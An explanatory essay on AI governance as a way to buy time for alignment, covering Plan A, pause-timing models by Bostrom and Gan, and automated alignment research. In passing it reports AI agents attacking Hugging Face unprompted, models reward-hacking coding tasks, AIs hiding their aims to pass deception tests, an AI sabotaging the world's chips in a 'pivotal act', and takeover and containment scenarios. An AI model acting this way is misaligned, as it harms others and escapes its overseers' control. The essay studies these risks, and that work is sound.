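# AI governance as a way to buy time for alignment, and as a lasting solution

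## The two views and where they came from

AI governance is the laws, treaties, standards, inspections and company rules that decide who may build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and how. Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including research into how to do so. Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data and reward them for good results, rather than writing in their goals line by line. The trained systems sometimes behave in ways that nobody asked for.

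With today's systems, that is often only a nuisance. The larger worry is a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody is known to have built one. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might thwart every attempt to correct it or switch it off, and some researchers think it would probably kill everyone. Training one would presumably take an enormous amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). Compute interests governments because it is hard to hide. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies can design AI chips, only a few factories can make them, and most of the chips sit in data centres the size of small cities.

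People who share the worry disagree about what governance is for. On the delay view, it mainly buys time. Companies are making AI more capable faster than researchers are learning to make it reliable, but researchers may well catch up given enough time, which laws, treaties and limits on compute can provide. Once they do, most of the reason for holding AI back is gone, and in each further year of restriction people die whom better medicine could have saved.

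On the institutions view, no technical result ends the danger. A method for aligning AI protects people only if everyone able to build a powerful system uses it, and keeps using it decades from now when the hardware is cheap. It also doesn't help against an owner who means harm, because by the definition above, an AI that faithfully carries out a would-be dictator's orders is perfectly aligned. Lasting protection has to come from permanent institutions, verification (how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it), and power spread so widely that no company, government or machine can take everything. Alignment research is still worth having as a complement to these protections.

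### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

Much of the disagreement conflates whether solving alignment is necessary for a good outcome with whether it is sufficient. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, and governance has a different role under each of the four combinations of answers.

| Is solving alignment necessary? | Is it sufficient? | The job of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A bridge: hold dangerous systems back until a solution exists, then step aside |
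| Yes | No | A bridge and a permanent guard: hold systems back, then make sure that everyone uses the solution and nobody uses aligned AI to seize power |
| No | Yes | An alternative route: a ban that held would keep people safe too, so governance competes with alignment research for money and effort |
| No | No | The main protection, for good |

The pure delay view answers yes to both questions, and the institutions view answers no to both. Much serious work falls in between. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends a long slowdown in which researchers can solve alignment, but it says that alignment alone would probably not be enough. It predicts that if companies somehow aligned their AIs in the middle of a race, a tiny group, possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

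Some of the disagreement is about words, because whether alignment is necessary depends on what "a good outcome" means. If survival is enough, a ban on superintelligence that never failed would achieve it without alignment. If a good outcome also includes what a superintelligence could do for medicine or prosperity, somebody has to make a safe one eventually. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide halt, uses the broader meaning. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy".

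Whether solving alignment is enough depends on what "solved" means. If one company learns to align its own model, its rivals could still build an unsafe one. A reader who instead pictures a solution so cheap and convenient that every developer adopts it voluntarily will understandably find the institutions view exaggerated.

Few writers fit in just one row of the table, so it is usually more useful for sorting arguments than people. Seth Herd and cousin_it exchanged private drafts on where money and effort should go, and each had persuaded the other on many points by the time they published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants extra time for alignment research, which is the delay view. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also holds that the size of the risk depends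 on the societies that govern AI as well as on the people who build it, and he proposes principles for legislation.

### The small team that would get there first

For most of the field's history, hardly anyone planned on governance. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Bourgon, the aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this theory was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment, which it then called the Friendly AI problem.

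This led to the hope that a small, careful group would solve the problem and build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) later parodied this reasoning. In the parody, some people spend a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, then give up. When asked whether they could try to stop others from building dangerous AI instead, they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate so many people.

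A small team could hope to save the world only if it built the first safe AI and used it to stop everyone else from ever building an unsafe one. Yudkowsky called a single intervention that would achieve this a "pivotal act". The toy example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. In a later version, the AI quietly altered the chips so that they could no longer run AI.

The pivotal act made alignment seem sufficient, because one aligned system could use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Without such an act, a safe AI at one company does nothing to stop the next company, so something else has to. The idea was always uncomfortable because it requires a private group to destroy or sabotage other people's property all over the world without permission, and the AI would have to keep doing so whenever somebody designed a new chip. The idea has since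 gone out of fashion, and companies and governments now talk about regulation and non-proliferation instead.

Suppose governments have to stop careless developers from building superintelligence indefinitely, even after careful developers have learned to align it. Governments able to do that could also stop the careful developers. Safety would then depend on regulation whether or not anyone had solved alignment, and the reason to solve alignment would be to gain the technology's benefits. This is one of the most direct arguments for the institutions view, and it starts from Yudkowsky's premise that aligning a single AI does not stop the others. The argument would fail if aligned AIs could reliably defend people against unaligned ones and defence permanently stayed ahead of attack, because neither a pivotal act nor permanent regulation would then be needed. Whether defence would stay ahead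 is an open question.

### 2022 and 2023: the turn to slowing AI

In the December 2022 essay, Grace tried to persuade people who feared AI to take slowing it seriously. Grace used "slowing" to cover a general fall in funding, a shift of effort towards less dangerous research, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Grace was cautious about whether to try some of this, saying the first guess should be "a strong 'probably'". Grace was more confident that researchers applied a double standard, because they met enormous difficulties in alignment with enormous effort but treated difficulties in coordination as a reason to stop thinking.

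The essay lists the usual objections to slowing AI. Slowing would mostly hold back careful developers in the United States, so reckless ones would build advanced AI first. It would also require worldwide agreement and antagonise friends inside the AI companies. Grace answers partly with precedents. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, and this came about without an explicit agreement between countries. These cases show that humanity doesn't always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence about AI, where companies can expect vast profits and governments a military advantage. Grace also lists nuclear and biological weapons, which are more comparable to AI, but leaves open how useful some of them are.

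Some other writers were also already urging alignment researchers in 2022 to switch to buying time. ChatGPT then brought the subject to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little, and argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs under an enforced international agreement. Later that spring the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

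MIRI changed its strategy in the same year. Its technical work had been going badly, and in December 2020 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed". Bourgon's update put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's new goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding had changed drastically and someone could keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. Failing that, MIRI wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they later decided to.

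Bourgon explained that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in some alignment-based way of dealing with the spread of dangerous AI, because the obstacles to a treaty were so obvious. That changed as MIRI became less hopeful that a technical solution would arrive in time and found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other known plan even less likely to. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's real strength, and a commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while putting people off technical work.

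In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that the new aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a newsletter the same year, MIRI described a halt long enough for the world "to find some realistic path forward", rather than a permanent ban. The path Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind was to enhance human intelligence first and then let the smarter humans work out alignment. One of the harshest proposed measures therefore comes from people who hold a version of the delay view, with a very long delay, so a policy's strictness is a poor guide to which view lies behind it.

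### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in July, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to and for reasons unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Dave Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. He then asked why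 the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

The argument of 2026 has its own shorthand, which comes from the AI Futures Project. Three of its labels matter most:

- **Plan A** is a negotiated slowdown, in which the United States, China and other countries check on one another and move carefully towards superintelligence, reaching it around 2040 in the group's scenario.
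- **Plan S** is an indefinite worldwide shutdown of the development of more capable AI.
- **Plan C** has the leading companies spend their lead, the time by which they are ahead of their nearest rival, on making their AI safe.

Writers use these labels differently. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) includes Plan S in a broad "Plan A" that covers any attempt at a global pause, and uses "Plan C" for nearly everything that might happen if the attempt fails. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the position that a company, an employee or a country should stop now, whatever the others do. Alexander wants a global pause first, but thinks SURA gives up the fallback for little or no gain.

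The replies came within days. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a global pause is the best plan and that it may well not happen, but doubted that reasonable calls to stop do much harm to the fallback. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a milder version of a unilateral pause, in which a company stops first and resumes if nobody follows. Grace's position had hardened by then. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she considered the danger of stopping AI too much minuscule compared with that of stopping it too late, and found it odd to fear that humanity would forget to start again.

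Alexander says that preparing for Plan C was the conventional wisdom until about 2023, before the plan had that name. It does look much like the small team that would get there first, now with billions of dollars behind it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He finds Plan C functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race, since both begin from the premise that "we are the good guys".

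## How delay is supposed to lower the risk

Plan A and Plan C both accept delay in exchange for safety. This is worthwhile only if research reduces the danger from AI faster than other losses accumulate. Every delay allows some deaths that better medicine could have prevented, and an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could wreck civilisation in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise.

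The case for delay depends on both the size of the risk and how much of it a year of research removes. If research never made AI any safer, even an enormous risk would be no reason to wait a year and then build the same thing, though it might be a very good reason never to build it.

### One more year

Let p be the chance that a superintelligence built this year kills everyone. Let b be the yearly background loss: the chance that something other than AI kills a given person, or ruins civilisation, while everyone waits. Suppose too that a safe superintelligence would put an end to the background losses. Then one more year of waiting pays if

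(1 − b) × (1 − p next year) > (1 − p this year)

The left side is the chance of getting through the year and then building successfully, and the right side is the chance that things go well if someone builds now. For the delay to be worthwhile, the risk from AI has to fall over the year by about b × (1 − p), which is a little less than b when the risk is small and much less when it is large. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two things. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

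Two values of b come from Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and published an essay on restraining AI development in March 2026. For anyone who cares about the people now alive, b is about 0.75% a year, based on recorded deaths of about 60 million a year among the world's 8 billion people. For anyone who cares mainly about civilisation surviving, he uses a guess of 0.1% a year, which corresponds to a 10% chance per century of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI.

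In an invented example, p starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, so p falls to 18%, then 16.2%. Building now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. With b at 0.75%, waiting a year raises that chance to 0.9925 × 0.82, or 81.4%. The gain shrinks each year because research removes a tenth of a smaller risk. After about 10 years, p is down to 7%, and waiting another year would lower the chance of a good outcome. With b at 0.1%, waiting keeps improving that chance for about 28 years, until p is about 1%.

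Anyone who follows this rule with the first value of b therefore builds superintelligence while it still has a 7% chance of killing everyone. This follows from counting the deaths on both sides, though it may sound monstrous. Carlsmith complains that some advocates of restraint skip this count and talk as though a pause would be worth it for a risk of 1% or less, whatever the rate of progress, or should last until somebody has a formal proof of safety. In the invented example, a 1% risk is almost exactly the break-even point even with the lower value of b.

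The answer also depends heavily on the speed of research. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting would not be worthwhile at all with b at 0.75%, but would be worthwhile for nearly 80 years with b at 0.1%. The 80-year figure is not meant literally, since b is unlikely to stay constant for that long. AI tools well short of superintelligence might reduce deaths from disease, which would strengthen the case for waiting, or help more people make biological weapons, which would weaken it. A safe superintelligence might also leave some existing dangers in place or create new ones, in which case people would lose less by waiting for it.

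Carlsmith concludes that waiting is worthwhile as long as research cuts the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. This assumes a pause that works perfectly and ends when it should.

### Bostrom's case for short waits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) did a more elaborate version of this calculation. He asked which launch date would give the people now alive the most expected years of life, and his results favoured shorter waits. He compared humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

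He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which he models as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine stops ageing and people die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, so they can expect about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch today or never, launching would be better at any risk of extinction below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. The cut-off is this high mainly because of the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

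The more useful model allows waiting. The risk starts at p₀ and decays at a constant rate r, and the best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. These are some of the waits that result, from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for discussion:

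| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
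| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Carlsmith concludes that what matters is roughly how fast the risk falls, even if it starts at 99%. That fits the bottom two rows, where the starting risk barely changes the best wait, but it fits the 10% row badly, where the best wait goes from 8 months to 9.4 years as the starting risk rises from 20% to 50%. The best wait is longest when progress is slow but still worth waiting for, because fast progress soon makes the risk low enough, and very slow progress reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait.

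The cell with a 20% risk and a 10% rate of progress matches the invented example on both inputs, but its best wait is 8 months instead of 10 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the death rate. Changing the rate in Bostrom's formula from 2.5% to 0.75% gives a wait of about 11 years. Neither rate is quite right. Among people alive today, deaths start near 0.75% a year and climb as they grow older, so the lower rate understates deaths during a long wait and the higher rate overstates deaths during a short one.

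Other reasonable changes in assumptions also alter the result for the same cell. Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero, and if people then value each extra year less the more years they already have, it rises to 1.1 years. The model is therefore little help in choosing how long to wait when the risk is middling. It is more convincing at the extremes, where a small risk seldom justifies a long wait and a large risk usually justifies at least a few years, provided that research is making real progress.

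The most common objection is that the sum counts only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, while a decade's delay would harm those generations very little, so including them favours longer waits. Carlsmith calls leaving them out "a morally glaring omission". Replying to a critic on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not defend counting only living people as correct, or as his own view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complicated ethics. In another exchange he argued that real governments take an even narrower view, since voters care little about foreigners, let alone people in future millennia. He is right about how governments decide, but that doesn't show that they decide well.

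The best date differs even among people alive today. The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds, so giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to bring Bostrom's best date forward. A healthy 25-year-old who campaigns for a 20-year pause would give up much less than many of the people they are asking to wait.

### A hazard that research can shrink

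All these calculations treat the danger as a single risk taken on launch day. Real AI companies run some risk every month, both from the models they already have and from each stronger one they train. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economics paper mainly about whether rival countries could keep a pause, models the danger as a hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe is likely to occur at any given moment if none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means a loss of control over AI or a comparable failure.

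hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

- **F** is the capability of the best AI. It runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.
- **h(F)** is the danger per month of having an AI of that capability in existence, even if nobody improves it.
- **k(F)** is the danger of moving up to a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, per unit of capability gained.
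- **Speed of progress** is how much F rises in a month.
- **S** is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is the constant 2.718. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

A pause sets the speed of progress to zero, so the second term in the brackets disappears. The first remains, because the existing AI can still do harm, but it shrinks as researchers add to S. If the developer only slows down, it still takes all the same steps up to F = 1, so the total danger from the steps is unchanged, but the developer spends more months at each level. In this model a slowdown reduces the risk only if the extra months produce enough safety knowledge to outweigh the extra exposure.

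Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In Gan's main scenario, companies go from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, or an H of ln 4 (about 1.39). A year of safety research at the usual effort adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), about 0.36. If a company did that research during a year's pause and then followed the same path, H would fall to about 0.49 and the probability to about 39%, or 40% including the small hazard of the pause itself.

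The drop from 75% to 40% is an input to Gan's calculation, not a result of it. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from August 2026. The group also judged that the risk would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause and works out what rate of research would give a 40% risk. Gan says that these are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates. Gan also cites much lower figures from other sources. A forecasting group gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5% to 10%.

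So the model cannot show that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, but it is useful for working out what else would have to be true for a pause to do that. Safety knowledge would have to carry over, because e^(−S) reduces the risk from every later AI by the same proportion. A method that researchers develop on a fairly weak AI would have to work just as well on one that is smarter than they are. Research would also have to reduce the hazard at a known, steady rate, and nobody has ever measured how much safety research reduces it.

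### When a pause must start and how long it must last

Regulators might want to promise a ceiling on the monthly hazard. They might also want to promise a deadline, because a rival could overtake a country whose companies stop for too long. Gan asks when a government could honestly promise both.

The scenario caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.049 a month, which is about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in any month. At full speed, the companies would exceed this cap after 13 of the 18 months. The deadline allows another 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up, for a total of 30.

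Without any safety research, the most capable AI at the end of that period would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Getting it under the ceiling takes nearly six halvings. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed rate of research, so all of them take at least 17 months, which fits within the 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule can fulfil both promises.

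This minimum leaves no chips for building anything. Gan's workable schedule starts with a year in which all compute goes to safety research. The company then follows its original development plan a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the same development work takes an eighth of the company's chips instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety. The schedule works as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. In that worst case it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers get no service for 30 months. A company seems unlikely to volunteer for this. Less demanding versions exist, but they need research to be more productive.

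For a pause at a later date, followed by development at the usual level of safety effort, there are three tests:

- It must start before the monthly hazard breaks the ceiling, because nothing that researchers learn later can undo a month of excessive danger.
- The AI that exists during the pause must itself be under the ceiling.
- The pause must last long enough to keep development under the ceiling after it resumes, yet still meet the deadline.

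Those tests can be impossible to pass. Suppose that research productivity triples as AI improves, and that half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. An immediate pause would then have to last 35.5 months to keep the hazard under the ceiling, but the deadline allows only 12, and no later start works either. If the government raises the ceiling to 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause works if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. But a hazard of 0.15 means about a 14% chance of catastrophe every month, which few people would consider safe. Even under the original ceiling, a hazard that stayed at the limit for the full 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

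The deadline depends on the rival, so a verified agreement in which the rival also stops could relax it. Without one, a company can pause only until the rival catches up, and that time is unrelated to how long the safety research takes. If research were half as productive as assumed, a company that slowed down just enough to stay within the ceiling would need 25 months of delay instead of 12. If it were a quarter as productive, the company would need 52 months.

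### A month now or a month later

The share of the risk that research removes each year probably depends on what AI exists at the time, though the invented example assumed it was constant. Bostrom thinks a pause would help most when a system that can match humans in all areas already exists but nobody has yet deployed it widely. Researchers, who until then could study only weaker systems, can probe the actual system, try out safeguards on it, and use it to help with the research. He expects very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

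In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for months or a few years at that late stage, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Some scenarios even favour speeding up beforehand to reach the productive stage sooner. In one, the best launch date is 1.3 years away, although the system would by default have taken 5 years to develop.

A late pause also gives developers time to test the real system. Bostrom models this with tests in which a system's probability of failing equals its true risk. These tests are good at exposing a very dangerous system, because it will keep failing, but a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The tests still help, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and delay the launch after failures.

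In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, a month's pause helps most at the start. The benefit shrinks as AI gets more capable and turns negative just before month 16 of 18. By then, keeping the existing AI around for another month adds more risk than the research removes, and most of the steps that the research could have made safer are already over. A year's pause at the start, with the chips for capability research moved to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

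Stronger AI may make the research more productive, but in Gan's model that alone doesn't favour starting the pause later, even if the yield triples. If half of the early knowledge goes stale, that alone also makes little difference. Together, the two effects move the best start to month 9. Starting then leaves a risk of 27%, against 30% for an immediate pause, so the timing of the pause matters far less than having one.

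The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gan's first month begins only when an AI can fully automate software engineering. That is late by most standards, and the scenario doesn't support stopping at the level of 2023's chatbots. Both models are compatible with Amodei's argument that extra time was worth little then and is worth a lot now.

Bostrom and Gan still differ on how safe it is to keep a powerful system unlaunched. In Bostrom's models, the finished system does no harm until launch, and the harm from waiting is mostly ordinary deaths. He also tries doubling the death rate during the pause, which shortens the best wait only modestly. In Gan's, the system is dangerous every month it exists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under evaluation, which supports Gan's assumption. Carlsmith adds that near-superhuman AI may make biological attacks easier,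 which is a reason for any pause to come before such AI exists. Bostrom shares this worry but concludes that a late pause should be short.

Bostrom also makes a political argument against stopping early. If a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a second one when it would help. The models omit this effect, which could matter more than anything they include.

### If research needs stronger models

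The case for delay is weakest if safety research on weaker models teaches developers almost nothing about stronger ones. An early one-year pause would then do little to lower the risk, and people would die during that year whom advanced AI might have saved. To learn how to avoid the danger, developers would have to build the stronger model, pause there, and hope that it is safe enough to study.

If safety research produced nothing at any stage, slowing down could increase the risk. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of a company's compute, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If the extra time yields no safety knowledge, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. A rule that makes companies use older AIs for their research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late,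 when the danger is greatest.

Oddly, a complete 12-month stop at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because chips pile up during the stop and the company then moves through the dangerous levels faster. This is a weak argument for pausing, since it assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it in a hurry. Gan notes that the result could reverse if haste adds danger, which is what many people worry about when they warn of an "overhang" of unused chips at the end of a pause.

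In the simplest of Bostrom's models, if waiting brings no progress on safety, it is best to launch at once, or never to launch if the starting risk is extremely high. Discounting the future lowers the risk at which never launching becomes best, but a temporary pause is still always worse than one of those two choices, unless it reveals how large the risk is. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect very little from current alignment research, want to use a long halt to make humans smarter first.

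## What the time is used for, and who decides when it ends

Most advocates of a pause want to use it for something other than making humans smarter. The AI Futures Project has the most detailed plan. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario it published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and AI does most of the alignment research in the meantime. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a year-by-year summary by the Japanese AI consultant Ryuta Hamamoto, reports the project's estimates that something like Plan A has a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

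### Plan A's schedule

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. All new training runs stop while the two countries set up checks on each other, and most other countries join |
| 2030 | Research restarts, and companies have to publish how they train their models |
| 2030–2035 | AI gets more capable under a shared ceiling, which the United States and China raise together |
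| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising |
| 2035–2040 | Those AIs do most of the work on alignment |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the rules, and a careful advance towards superintelligence begins |

The 2029 stop is short and mostly serves to get the deal working. The long stop comes in 2035. In between, Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries go as fast as they can without compromising on safety, partly because they don't expect the deal to last forever.

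Alexander's reason for stopping at the level of top human experts is that such AIs would still resemble today's, so alignment methods that mostly work now might mostly work on them. If the methods failed, people could still contain these AIs, but they could not contain a superintelligence.

Plan A would increase the computing power used for safety far more than it would increase the time available. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimates that the most dangerous stretch, from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world, would last about six years under Plan A and about one year in a full-speed race. He expects safety work to use 100 billion chip-years of computing power under Plan A, 200,000 times the 500,000 chip-years it would use in the race.

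*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another co-author, defends this emphasis. It argues that five years of delay can lower the risk more than ten if researchers have capable AIs to help them and are studying the right kind of system. If the world had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers might have had to throw away most of what they learned.

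A slowdown also lets developers choose safer designs that cost more to run. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people can read. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might be several times more efficient, but it could form plans that nobody could read. A company in a race would be tempted to switch to such a model, but two countries with a working agreement could ban the switch and use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

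### From contained AIs to trusted ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, describes the alignment work in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Once the AIs are contained, researchers do fairly ordinary science on them. They change the training, see how the AIs' behaviour changes, and develop better ways of reading what the AIs are thinking. Some of the work is fixing known problems. For example, companies probably train their models on some coding tasks that have no honest solution, so a model can earn a reward only by cheating. The companies know about this, but fixing it isn't their highest priority while they are racing.

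Kokotajlo expects that, with a couple of years and a huge investment, this work would produce expert-level AIs with a strong aversion to lying, and textbooks explaining how the training instilled it. He calls these AIs only "non-robustly" aligned. Nobody could prove that such an AI would stay honest in a situation unlike any in its tests, or that its successors would be honest too.

These AIs then take on the harder problem. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but that a billion honest AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly finish in a few years. They might design systems that people can prove things about, or build a chain of trust in which each generation of AI designs a more trustworthy one. If no robust solution turns up, the pause continues. Kokotajlo's optimism depends on governments carrying out Plan A really well. Asked what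 he expects in reality, he said "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

The most doubtful step is getting from AIs that seem honest to AIs that are honest. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the right answer is probably to back off from modern methods altogether, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in the plan because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down.

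*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated alignment research could fail even without a dishonest AI. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. AIs may make systematic mistakes in these tasks that neither humans nor other AIs notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. This is worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have no solution can wait.

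### The handover

In Alexander's account, if the research succeeds, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to aligned AIs around 2040, while humans keep the "policy layer". A president would still make the day-to-day decisions. But if someone staged a coup and tried to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

The reasoning is that once AI is trustworthy, the main remaining dangers come from people, who might break the deal, cheat on it or start a war. Taking the most dangerous powers away from them also removes most of the reason to hurry. An alignment method good enough for human-level AIs may not be good enough for a superintelligence, so the AIs could take until 2100 to be sure of the next step. In the scenario, they start on that step almost at once, which Alexander says is only for the sake of the story.

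The handover would be very hard to undo. By the end of the scenario, AIs run so many institutions and so much equipment that, in Hamamoto's summary, humans could no longer shut it all down. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan while the group was writing it, would prefer a slower handover. Mowshowitz says he would too, and so would the group that wrote it.

### What AI could do for alignment by late 2026

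In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training data and methods, tested them and used the scores to improve them. They had to reduce each fault without making the model much less capable.

The AI agents managed it for all ten. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. On deception, the AI closed 85% of the safety gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't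 help.

The contest wasn't quite even, because the humans got one attempt and the AI could learn from repeated tests. In practice, though, being able to run many cheap experiments is a real advantage. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment that showed the same advantage. Nine AI agents worked on a problem in which a score of 1 meant doing as well as a model trained on the correct answers. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined research, for about $18,000.

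AI can already do useful alignment research when a score shows whether it has succeeded. This supports Plan A's early stage, in which researchers remove known faults, but it provides much less evidence about the later stages. A model that hid its real aims until it no longer needed to could get an excellent score on a deception benchmark, and Kokotajlo worries most about this kind of failure.

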